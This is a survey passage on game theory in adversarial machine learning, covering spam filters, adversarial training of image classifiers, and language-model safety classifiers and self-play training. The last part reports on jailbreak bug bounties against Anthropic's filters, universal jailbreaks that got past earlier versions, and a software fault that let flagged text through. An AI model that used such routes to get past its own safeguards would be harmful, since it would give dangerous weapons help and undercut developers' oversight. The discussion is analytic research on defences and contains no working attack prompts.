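The order of play made little difference. The Stackelberg filter with a logistic loss for senders beat the Nash filter on 16 slices and lost on 14, with 50 undecided. With the simpler linear loss, the Stackelberg filter won 17 and lost 33, so the choice of loss mattered more.

The counts overstate the independent evidence, because neighbouring slices contain similar mail and all 20 repetitions drew their training samples from the same 4,000 messages. A result of 57 to 2 is still strong evidence of a difference, but 16 to 14 would be weak evidence even if the comparisons were independent.

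On TREC 2007 most of the filters performed about equally well, though Nash and the Stackelberg filters with linear and logistic losses did slightly better than the rest. Brückner and Scheffer attribute the similar results to the short period the dataset covers, in which spam had little time to change. If they are right, a provider that can retrain its filter every few weeks has little reason to use a game-theoretic one.

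On the email provider's archive, Brückner and Scheffer varied the training set from 50 to 3,200 messages. All the game filters except worst-case Stackelberg were clearly more accurate than the ordinary ones, but they took considerably longer to train. As the training set grew, the difference in accuracy shrank and the difference in training time widened. The linear Stackelberg filter was the fastest of the game filters to train. A large provider has millions of labelled messages, so it would need the most extra computing time for the smallest gain in accuracy.

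A more basic limit of the design is that nobody wrote the later spam to beat these filters. Spammers in 2009 were responding to the filters providers were running then, and none of them had seen a research model trained on 400 old messages. The experiment therefore usefully measures how well each filter copes with the way spam really drifted, but it cannot show how any of them would perform against spammers adapting to it. It also provides almost no evidence about commitment, because the Nash and Stackelberg models differ only in whether senders respond to the filter in front of them. No sender did so here, so one would expect the draw between the two models.

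The game filters may also have succeeded because training against imagined rewriting makes a filter more cautious when it has little evidence. That would help with small samples and drifting data even if spammers never reasoned about the filter. Brückner and Scheffer chose the penalty parameters by cross-validation on the 400 training messages, in which no sender was responding to the new filter. The penalty for rewriting was therefore chosen because it worked well on old mail, and nobody estimated it from spammers' behaviour.

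### Attacks aimed at the filter, and random weights

Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested filters against attacks aimed directly at them and proposed a new filter based on a randomised prediction game. In this game, the designer chooses a mean and a variance for each of the filter's weights and draws the weights from the resulting normal distributions, while the attacker does the same for the features of each message. Each side minimises its expected loss, and the solution is again a Nash equilibrium. Because the attacker does not know the exact weights, they should have to change more words to be equally confident of getting a message through.

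In Rota Bulò and colleagues' version, an equilibrium always exists but may not be unique. They accept this because guaranteeing uniqueness would mean raising the penalty on the filter's weights or on the attacker's changes, which they argue could leave the filter with too loose a boundary around real mail. This is a reasonable objection to the conditions of the 2012 theorem, which can make the equilibrium unique by weakening the attacker in the model.

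The spam test used 1,000 words from TREC 2007 as features, with 1,000 early messages for training and about 2,000 later ones for testing. The simulated attacker knew the filter perfectly and could add or remove a limited number of words, starting with those that had the largest weights. Filters were scored by the share of spam they caught when they wrongly blocked 1% of real mail.

Without an attack, all the filters did about equally well. Under attack, only the invariant support vector machine and the randomised filter held up better than an ordinary support vector machine. The Nash filter without randomisation did no better than the ordinary one. In the 2011 comparison, a closely related Nash filter had beaten the invariant support vector machine 40 to 6. The ranking most likely reversed because the adversaries were different. Real spammers had not seen the filters in 2011, while the simulated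 attacker of 2016 knew the weights and was designed only to evade them, which is close to the kind of attacker a worst-case filter is built for. A similar test on malicious PDF files gave the same ranking, though the two more robust filters caught slightly fewer malicious files when there was no attack.

Rota Bulò and colleagues chose each filter's settings by testing how well the filter withstood this same attack on a separate set of messages. They deliberately made the attack different from the one in each filter's model, but they had already tuned the filters against it. A trick that nobody had simulated would be a harder test.

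Rota Bulò and colleagues leave open how much randomising contributed. They attribute the result to the two successful filters spreading their weights more evenly, which forces an attacker to change more words. That is the same protection as in the four-word example, and it needs no random draw. Their test also gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the filter, so randomising could conceal little. The benefit may have come from training against a wide range of attacks, with the unpredictability of the finished filter adding little.

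### Random thresholds

Randomising has a clearer purpose when the designer must choose a cut-off. Dritsoula et al. (2017) study a game in which ordinary users behave at random and do not compete. The attacker weighs the benefit of an attack against the penalty for being detected, and the defender weighs correct detections against false alarms. Dritsoula et al. give an efficient algorithm for finding all the game's Nash equilibria.

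A small example shows why a random threshold can help. Suppose the provider lets no account send more than 13 messages an hour. A spammer earns 1 for every message an account sends and loses 10 if the provider flags the account. If the provider flags every account that sends more than four messages in the hour, the spammer sends exactly four and earns 4, because even 13 messages would bring in only 3 after the flag. The provider also flags every honest user who sends five or more. Now let the provider draw the threshold afresh for each account and hour, with equal probability, from the whole numbers 4 to 13. An account that sends $v$ messages, for $v$ between 4 and 13, gets flagged with probability $(v-4)/10$, so the spammer expects

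$$v - 10 \times \frac{v-4}{10} = 4$$

The spammer can still gain no more than 4, but an honest user who sends six messages now has a 20% chance of being flagged instead of a certainty. If the provider's loss equals the spammer's net gain, the random threshold adds nothing to that loss and prevents most of the false alarms on moderately busy accounts.

As in the two-feature game, the provider can publish the range but has to keep each draw secret. A spammer who knew this hour's threshold was 13 would send 13 messages and earn 13. Drawing one threshold a day for all accounts would be almost as bad as revealing the draw, since a spammer could find the threshold with a few test accounts in the morning and use it until midnight.

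## Image classifiers: worst-case training, random choice and hidden gradients

A spammer can change only so many words before a message stops selling anything. Images give an attacker more room, because changing every pixel too slightly for people to notice can produce an adversarial example, an image that makes a neural network mistake a cat for a truck. Work by Biggio and colleagues in 2013 and Szegedy and colleagues in 2014 drew wide attention to the problem, which matters for face recognition, malware detection and self-driving cars.

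The tests on old email used later spam that nobody had written to beat the filters being compared. Researchers who study images can attack their own classifiers, usually with full knowledge of the weights, so their tests include an adversary who responds. They have deliberately tried worst-case training and random choice, but their use of concealment has mostly been accidental.

### Training against the worst change

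Tiny changes to an image can have a large combined effect because an attacker can make many of them at once. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, has images 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Changing one number by 8/255, or about 0.03, moves the total by about 0.0003, but changing all of them by that amount, with every change pushing the total the same way, moves it by about 0.96.

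The standard defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out as a problem in robust optimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss. The designer first chooses the perturbation set $S$, which is the uncertainty set of this problem. Most commonly, $S$ contains every change that alters each colour value by at most $\varepsilon$, often 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The idea is that people would hardly notice such a change, so the correct label stays the same.

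Solving the inner maximisation means finding the change in $S$ that raises the loss most, which amounts to attacking the network. Nobody can search the whole set, so Mądry and colleagues use the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each colour value would raise or lower the loss. Their method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point in $S$, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any value that has passed the limit to that limit. For CIFAR-10, they take seven such steps per image during training.

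The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights as in ordinary training, but on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this step if the loss is smooth and the altered images are the worst cases. Under those conditions, an adjustment that lowers the loss on these images also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

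A robust solution comes with a guarantee only if the inner search finds the worst change, which it might miss. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times from random points on a handful of images. The searches ended in many different places but with nearly the same loss, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. This is good evidence but not proof, and they accepted that isolated, more damaging changes might exist.

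With ordinary training, their network classified 95.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With adversarial training, it classified 87.3% correctly when the images were unaltered and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. On MNIST, an easier collection of handwritten digits, the figures after adversarial training were 98.8% and 89.3%.

Scores have risen considerably since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. The best CIFAR-10 model in the survey classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The survey appeared in July 2026, but its newest model dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks the model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) first. That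 model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, a robust accuracy of 73.7%.

Some of those 2,629 mistakes may be unavoidable. After a small study with human testers and GPT-4, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* classes 727 of the altered images as invalid. For these images, the usual perturbation set seems too large, because a change within the limit can spoil the picture. The human testers' average accuracy works out at about 90%, close to the ceiling the paper extrapolates for neural networks.

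### What robustness costs

The most visible drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found a mean drop of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection where the usual limit is 4 instead of 8. About half the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the drop on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points, but that figure comes from just ten models. Roughly a quarter of the robust CIFAR models also trained on extra data, which may hide part of the drop.

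Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that a trade-off of this kind can be inherent in the data. In their example, one feature agrees with the label most of the time, for example 95%, and is hard to alter. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with the label but together predict it almost perfectly, and an attacker can reverse all of them with tiny changes. An ordinary classifier relies on the weak features, so it is nearly always right unless it is attacked. A robust classifier has to ignore them, so it is wrong 5% of the time. How closely real photographs resemble this example is an open question. Bunzel finds that the gap has narrowed over the years but has not closed.

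Adversarial training also takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each of the seven attack steps needs a forward and backward pass through the network, as does the weight update. The network has to be larger too. When Mądry and colleagues trained a small network against strong attacks, it gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training of the same network worked. One of the leading CIFAR-100 models on RobustBench also used 50 million synthetic images, a thousand for every real image in the training set.

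Taking one attack step instead of seven reduces the computation needed for training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that, with a limit of 8, a network trained this way scored 84.89% on unaltered images and 0% under AutoAttack. Refined one-step methods avoided this collapse, and the best of them scored 42.43% under attack and 79.81% on unaltered images.

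The protection also weakens outside $S$. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier withstood changes up to the limit used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply for slightly larger ones. An attacker can also leave most of the image alone and alter a few values a lot. Researchers often measure such changes by the square root of the sum of their squares. If the limit on this measure is 0.5, an attacker can change a single value by 0.5, sixteen times what the standard set allows.

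Mądry and colleagues reported that their digit classifier also resisted attacks measured in this way. Schott and colleagues tested it with a wider range of attacks in 2018 and found it highly vulnerable. When the attacker could change a few pixels by any amount, it was less robust than an undefended network. *Auto-ART* (2026), which covers ten RobustBench models and three measures of change, likewise reports that testing with several measures exposes failures that a single one misses. None of these measures accounts for an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object.

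### When the robust model is not worth having

Most tests alter either every image or none. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, asked what a designer should do if only a share $\rho$ of the images is under attack. A model with accuracy $a$ on unaltered images and $r$ on altered ones then classifies a fraction $(1-\rho)a + \rho r$ correctly. Let $\Delta a$ be the accuracy that the robust model gives up on unaltered images and $\Delta r$ the accuracy that it gains on altered ones. The two models do equally well when

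$$\rho^{*} = \frac{\Delta a}{\Delta a + \Delta r}$$

Mądry and colleagues' undefended model makes fewer mistakes overall than their defended one unless more than about 17% of images are under attack.

Samsinger and colleagues place this comparison in a game where the attacker can reach only a certain share of the images and decides whether attacking is worthwhile. If attacks cost little and failed ones go unpunished, a rational attacker will alter every image within reach. Even knowing this, the designer should choose the ordinary model if the attacker's reach is below the break-even share. They think the attacker's reach could realistically be as low as 1%. Above the break-even share, both sides may randomise if attacking is worthwhile against the ordinary model but not against the robust one. The attacker then attacks just often enough to leave the designer indifferent between the two models.

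The table applies the formula to the most robust models in Bunzel's survey, comparing each with the best ordinary model for the same images. The calculation assumes that the ordinary model gets every altered image wrong.

| Images and limit | Robust model, unaltered | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, 8/255** | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.3% |
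| **ImageNet, 4/255** | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 16.4% |
| **CIFAR-100, 8/255** | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 31.9% |

So even the best robust models are hard to justify for a service that sorts holiday photographs. But the formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake on an altered image does $k$ times as much harm, the break-even share becomes $\Delta a/(\Delta a + k\,\Delta r)$. With $k = 100$, the CIFAR-10 figure falls from 7.3% to 0.08%. A designer trying to keep malware off a network or intruders out of a building could well face that many attacks. The formula also leaves out the possibility that attacks may become more common once people discover that the classifier is undefended.

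### Why no fixed classifier is an equilibrium

Adversarial training prepares a network for attacks on its current version. When training ends, the attacker can look for new weaknesses in the finished network, which raises the question of whether the process could ever settle. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats the process as a zero-sum game between designer and attacker.

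If attacks carry no penalty, the game can have a strange equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every image as far as possible towards the boundary between the classes, including images that no permitted change could carry across it. When both classes move towards each other equally, the best boundary stays where it was and neither side has a reason to change strategy. Real attackers would not waste effort like this, so Pinot and colleagues add a penalty, either for each altered image or for the size of the change. They prove that with either penalty, however small, there is no equilibrium in deterministic strategies.

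Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs. An attacker who is penalised for every change alters only the images close enough to the boundary to cross it. After the attack, the images just on the dog side are all disguised cats, because the dogs that were there are now disguised as cats. The designer's best reply is to swap the labels near the boundary. The classifier then labels the disguised images correctly, so the attacker has to find new disguises. Each side keeps reacting to the other, as in the game with features A and B.

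Adversarial training will therefore never produce a perfect defence in this game. Pinot and colleagues also show that an attack designed without knowledge of the classifier is always weaker than one tailored to it, so the attacker benefits from moving second.

### What randomising can do

The designer can respond by choosing between classifiers at random for each image. Pinot and colleagues prove that, for any fixed classifier, some mixture of it with a second classifier does better in the worst case. The second classifier is the best reply to the optimal attack on the first.

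The proof depends on the attacker's costs. Suppose that fooling the classifier is worth 1 to the attacker and altering an image costs 0.3. The designer uses the original classifier 80% of the time and a second one otherwise. A change that fools only the original now earns the attacker $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$, down from 0.7. A change that fools only the second earns $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, so the attacker won't make it. If changes were free, the attacker would make both kinds.

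Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, study the game in which attacks carry no penalty and both sides can randomise. They prove that von Neumann's minimax theorem extends to this game, even though it has infinitely many possible classifiers and attacks. If the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, pairs of mixed strategies can therefore come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. An exact equilibrium exists if the designer is choosing among finitely many classifiers.

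In their example, all the data lie on a line. Half the cases are labelled −1 and sit at 0. The rest are labelled +1 and are split equally between the points −1 and 1. The attacker can move any case by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 to the left of −½ and −1 elsewhere, and another answers +1 to the right of ½ and −1 elsewhere. The attacker can make either classifier wrong about every case. If the designer tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker can still fool both about the +1 cases by moving them to 0. But the attacker can move a −1 case only left or right, which fools just one of the classifiers, so the overall loss falls from 1 to ¾.

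But a classifier that always answers −1 has a loss of only ½, whatever the attacker does. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved in 2023 that, when there are two classes and attacks carry no penalty, every randomised classifier has a fixed one that does at least as well. One proof uses $h(x)$, the probability that the randomised classifier answers +1. Each threshold from 0 to 1 gives a fixed rule that answers +1 wherever $h(x)$ is above it. The average worst-case loss of these rules equals that of the randomised classifier, so at least one of them must be as good. In the example, thresholds below ½ give a loss of 1 and higher ones a loss of ½, so the average is ¾.

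Randomising can still help a designer with a limited choice of classifiers, who may have no way of training the fixed rule. It can also help when attacks carry a penalty for the attacker, because a lower chance of success makes some of them not worth trying. This is consistent with Pinot and colleagues' theorem, which depends on such a penalty. If there is no penalty and the designer has a wide choice of classifiers, randomising helps much less.

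### Testing the random classifiers again

Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the first adversarially and used it 80% of the time. They trained the second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made against the first. The mixture's accuracy was 0.55 against a projected gradient descent attack adapted to it, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. On unaltered images the mixture scored 0.80 and the single network 0.83.

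A gain of 13 points for so little extra work would be remarkable, but simple arithmetic casts doubt on it. Imagine an attacker who ignores the second network and uses the attack that leaves a single network with an accuracy of 0.42. Even if the second network then classified every altered image correctly, the mixture's accuracy would be

$$0.8 \times 0.42 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.536$$

The reported 0.55 exceeds this limit. If the first network in the mixture was about as robust as the one tested alone, the adapted attack did less damage than an attack that ignored the mixture.

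Dbouk and Shanbhag reached a similar conclusion through a much fuller analysis in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022). They showed that the adapted attack can fail to find a damaging change even when one exists, which makes random ensembles look safer than they are. Under a stronger attack, the ensembles they tested were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network. Pinot and colleagues had tested their method carefully, giving the attacker the exact probabilities and five times as many steps as in training. They had also warned that their method did not guarantee accuracy.

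Meunier and colleagues claim less for their own mixtures. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by a little over one percentage point against a stronger version of projected gradient descent, without losing accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Meunier and colleagues ran each set-up only twice and reported the better result, so a one-point gain is weak evidence that mixtures help. A designer with that much computing power might do better to train one larger network, since greater capacity helped a good deal in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

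As with the randomised spam filter, it is unclear how much the random draw contributed. Testing the same networks combined into one fixed classifier would help answer this in both cases.

### Gradients hidden by accident

Keeping a classifier's weights secret gives some protection. Mądry and colleagues measured how much by attacking their CIFAR-10 network with the same seven-step method, with and without access to its weights. With access, the attack reduced accuracy to 50.0%. When the attacker instead prepared the images on a separate copy trained in the same way, accuracy was 64.2%. With a copy trained in the ordinary way, it was 86.0%, hardly lower than on unaltered images. The price of opacity, as defined for lending, was thus about −14 points against an attacker who knew the training method and −36 against one who guessed it wrongly. An attacker who could also send test images and study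 the answers would probably reduce this protection.

Other defences concealed the gradient without their designers intending it. Attackers use the gradient to find changes that raise the loss. If a classifier's output stays flat as the image changes, then jumps to the wrong answer, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows it makes no progress, even though the wrong answer is as close as before. Defences that process the image in abrupt steps, add randomness or pass it through a very long chain of calculations can all have this effect. The designer sees the standard attack fail and wrongly concludes that the network is robust.

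Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner called the problem obfuscated gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), they examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but gave no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

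Unlike an ordinary leak, these failures required no theft, because the attacker in these tests already knew the whole system, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes. The defences held only until someone designed an attack specifically against them. A lender who hides a scoring rule knows it is hidden and can plan for its discovery, but someone who hides a gradient by accident has no reason to, because they believe the weakness is gone.

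Smaller cases still turn up among the highest-ranked models. MeanSparse, the method behind the 75.28% on CIFAR-10, is added to networks that have already had adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 it appeared to raise one network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78%. After a stronger attack, RobustBench now lists its best known robust accuracy as 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the network without MeanSparse. The loss of the whole gain is a reason to treat the method's CIFAR-10 record with caution.

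### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Researchers concluded from these failures that each defence should be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed specifically against it by someone who knows exactly how it works. A defence that has withstood only attacks made for other systems may still fail against an adaptive one.

A few simple checks can show that an attack is too weak. Taking more steps should not make it less successful, and an attacker who sees only the classifier's answers should not do better than one who sees its weights. Accuracy should also collapse once the permitted change is large enough. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier report of 70% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel value by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of just over 0.5 is enough to turn any image a uniform grey, leaving nothing to recognise, so the reported figure must have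 come from a weak attack.

AutoAttack gives everyone the same minimum test, and models often score lower on it than their designers reported. One of the refined one-step methods in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.31% against projected gradient descent with 50 steps but 42.43% against AutoAttack. Designers can come to rely on what a fixed test misses, knowingly or not, so RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for a model and marks AutoAttack results that may be unreliable.

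Following the rule takes skill. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had all tried to test them with adaptive attacks. An attack may fail only because it was a poor one, so a classifier's accuracy under the attacks tested is an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy. A proof can give a lower limit. Adding random noise to an image many times and taking the classifier's most common answer can guarantee, for some images, that no change below a certain size will alter the result. But an attacker may be able to make a larger change, or one of a different kind.

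## Language models: safety classifiers and training by self-play

An image researcher can write down which changes a classifier has to withstand, such as a shift of up to 8 in every colour value, but nobody can do the same for language, because there are endless ways to phrase a request. This makes it hard for companies to stop people from using language models to build chemical or biological weapons. They train their models to refuse such requests, and some users respond with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer anyway.

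Some developers add a safety classifier, a filter that predicts from a conversation whether the model is about to give dangerous help. Others train the model itself against an attacking model that learns at the same time. The classifiers use ideas from robust optimisation, and the joint training comes from game theory.

### Filters trained on invented attempts

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built for its Claude models. The paper focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every dangerous question in a field. An attack that works only now and then is of limited use to a novice who wants to make a weapon, because the novice needs many detailed answers and can't tell which ones are wrong.

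Training starts from a constitution, a plain-English list of what the filters should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and what they should block, such as advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category. Anthropic then translates, rewords and disguises these, and has a model invent further attacks. It also adds a large pool of harmless text. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real attempts.

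One classifier checks what the user writes and another checks the model's answer as it appears. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, the second classifier estimates the probability $p_t$ that the complete answer will be harmful. It stops the answer as soon as $p_t$ exceeds a threshold $c$, so the user sees the whole answer only if

$$\max_t\ p_t \le c$$

A single false alarm anywhere cuts off a harmless answer. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping refusals on public collections of ordinary requests below set limits.

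This resembles robust optimisation but solves a different problem. Given $N$ training examples $a_i$ with labels $y_i$, the designer looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta;\, a_i,\, y_i)$$

Robust optimisation would replace the average with the largest loss over all the disguises in an uncertainty set. Attackers don't choose at random, so although a filter that catches 99.9% of the invented attempts has a small average loss, an attacker who finds one it misses can use it every time. The training also gives no guarantee against a disguise that Anthropic's programs never produced. Sharma and colleagues tested a filter on 5,681 attempts made with techniques they had kept out of its training data. That is good evidence that the filter generalises, though the techniques were all ones that Anthropic's researchers had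 read about or thought of.

### What the testers found

To see what attacks outsiders might think of, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, which runs such programmes. About 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unrestricted model's answer on a checklist of key facts. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a 90% interval from roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

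None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level, and only nine answered more than six. When the answers had to be as detailed as the unrestricted model's, no report answered more than five. One report had looked like a complete success, but it depended on a software fault that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. The researchers reasonably didn't count this against the classifier, though the result would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

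This is strong evidence about a filter that no company could use, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The increases that Anthropic quotes, 0.38 percentage points in refusals and 23.7% in computing, are for a later system that covers only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested that system with automated attacks, not a bounty, and it blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a later summary, gives the same refusal and computing figures but also mentions a bounty programme in which someone found a universal jailbreak.

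Partial protection may still help if building a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues describe, only as an illustration, a project in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate their most successful tester achieved. The chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is then $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, but an attack that works on one question may well work on the next, and an attacker who fails can try again.

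### A cheaper filter

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned the system after testers found ways past it. The new filter judges each answer together with the question, since an answer can look innocent by itself. To save computing, a linear probe first checks every exchange. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that Claude calculates anyway while it writes, so it costs almost nothing. If the probe's score is high, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

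$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A high score from the probe triggers a second check rather than a refusal, so many false alarms are acceptable. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second check.

The table compares four versions. An attack is high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

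| Version | High-risk attacks found | Testers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate filters for questions and answers** | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| **One filter for both together** | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| **Small filter, then a larger one** | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| **Probe, then a larger filter** | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

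The saving in computing is large and clear, but the fall in refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' main comparison suggests. They compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, and two of the other versions refused less than the final one. Some of the refused requests were presumably dangerous, so the share of harmless requests refused is even lower.

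The gain in robustness is also less certain than it appears from the table. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks. If testers find such attacks at random, they would still have a 12% chance of finding one or none. The difference between the last two versions could easily be due to chance. The versions also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards over time.

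Universal jailbreaks show a clearer trend. Four attacks got the oldest version to answer all eight questions, and one attack got the second version to do so after 100 hours of work. No one in the bounty programme found a universal attack on the third version, but experts working outside it did, with automated tools and considerable effort. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest version without finding one, but experts could well find one with more testing, as they did for the third version.

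Even a filter that attackers can get past may make manipulation less useful to them. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude on hard science questions using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who needs such a disguise therefore gets much less reliable answers. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that others may do less damage.

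### Training an attacker and a defender together

Anthropic's invented attempts are written before training, so they can't adapt to what the filter learns. In self-play, a method best known from board games, the attacker learns along with the defender. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both sides. As attacker, it rewrites a request to make it harder to handle correctly, and as defender it answers the rewritten request. A separate judge model scores the answer for safety and for whether any refusal was justified. Some of the requests are harmless, because a defender trained only on harmful ones could score well by refusing everything.

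In the simplest version of the game, the attacker uses a strategy $\pi_A$ to choose a prompt $x$, and the defender uses a strategy $\pi_D$ to choose an answer $y$. The judge's score $r$ is $-1$ for an unsafe answer and zero or more for a safe one. The attacker wants a low score and the defender a high one:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least zero. If some prompt got an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and give the defender a score of $-1$. But the defender can always refuse, which scores at least zero. It would therefore gain by changing its strategy, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

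A defender that refuses everything also meets this guarantee, and "safe" means only that the judge model scores the answer as safe. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the proof limits only the average score for each prompt. Suppose a defender gives a good answer that scores 1 nine times in ten, and otherwise gives a dangerous answer that scores −1. Its average is 0.8, so the theorem can allow this behaviour on a prompt that the attacker never sends at equilibrium.

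*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes that gap with a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender makes the best possible reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe fallback such as a refusal is always available, this defender never gives an unsafe answer, because switching to the fallback would raise its score. The proof is sound, but it assumes most of what a developer would like to achieve. Wen and colleagues call the exact equilibrium "generally intractable" to compute for large language models, and they approximate it by training each side in turn while holding the other fixed.

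### How far training gets

Liu and colleagues stopped training after 200 steps, which took a few hours on four processors. By then the defender gave safe answers to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts. But the success rate of the strongest of three other automated attack programs fell only from 76–88% of its targets before training to 62–80% afterwards, depending on the size of the model. That program attacks over several turns of conversation, while the training game lasts only one, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But the other two programs use a single turn, and they still succeeded between about 10% and 45% of the time. A defender at equilibrium would have given safe answers to their prompts, at least by its own judge's standards.

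Self-play generally worked better than training on a fixed set of attacks. The largest model tested on one collection of disguised harmful requests gave harmful answers to 74% of them before training, 51% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play. The share of harmless requests it answered hardly changed.

Training may not reach the equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues state that their theorem is "not a guarantee of convergence". The defender learns only from the prompts it receives, so any weakness the attacker never finds will remain. The attacker may also stop exploring. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The two sides can also keep cycling through strategies, as the designer and the adversary did in the two-feature game. If the defender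 becomes too strong for the attacker, it has little left to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes training the attacker beforehand to prevent this.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues think that using a zero-sum game is part of the problem. Brückner and Scheffer made a similar objection to zero-sum models of spam. An attacker that gains whenever the defender does badly can win by getting it to write gibberish, which is neither a proper refusal nor any help. Paulus and colleagues argue that training on this game won't get close to the equilibrium in practice. In their version, the attacker gains when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Real attackers have no interest in making a model refuse harmless requests, but rewarding the attacker for this during training helps to keep the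 defender useful.

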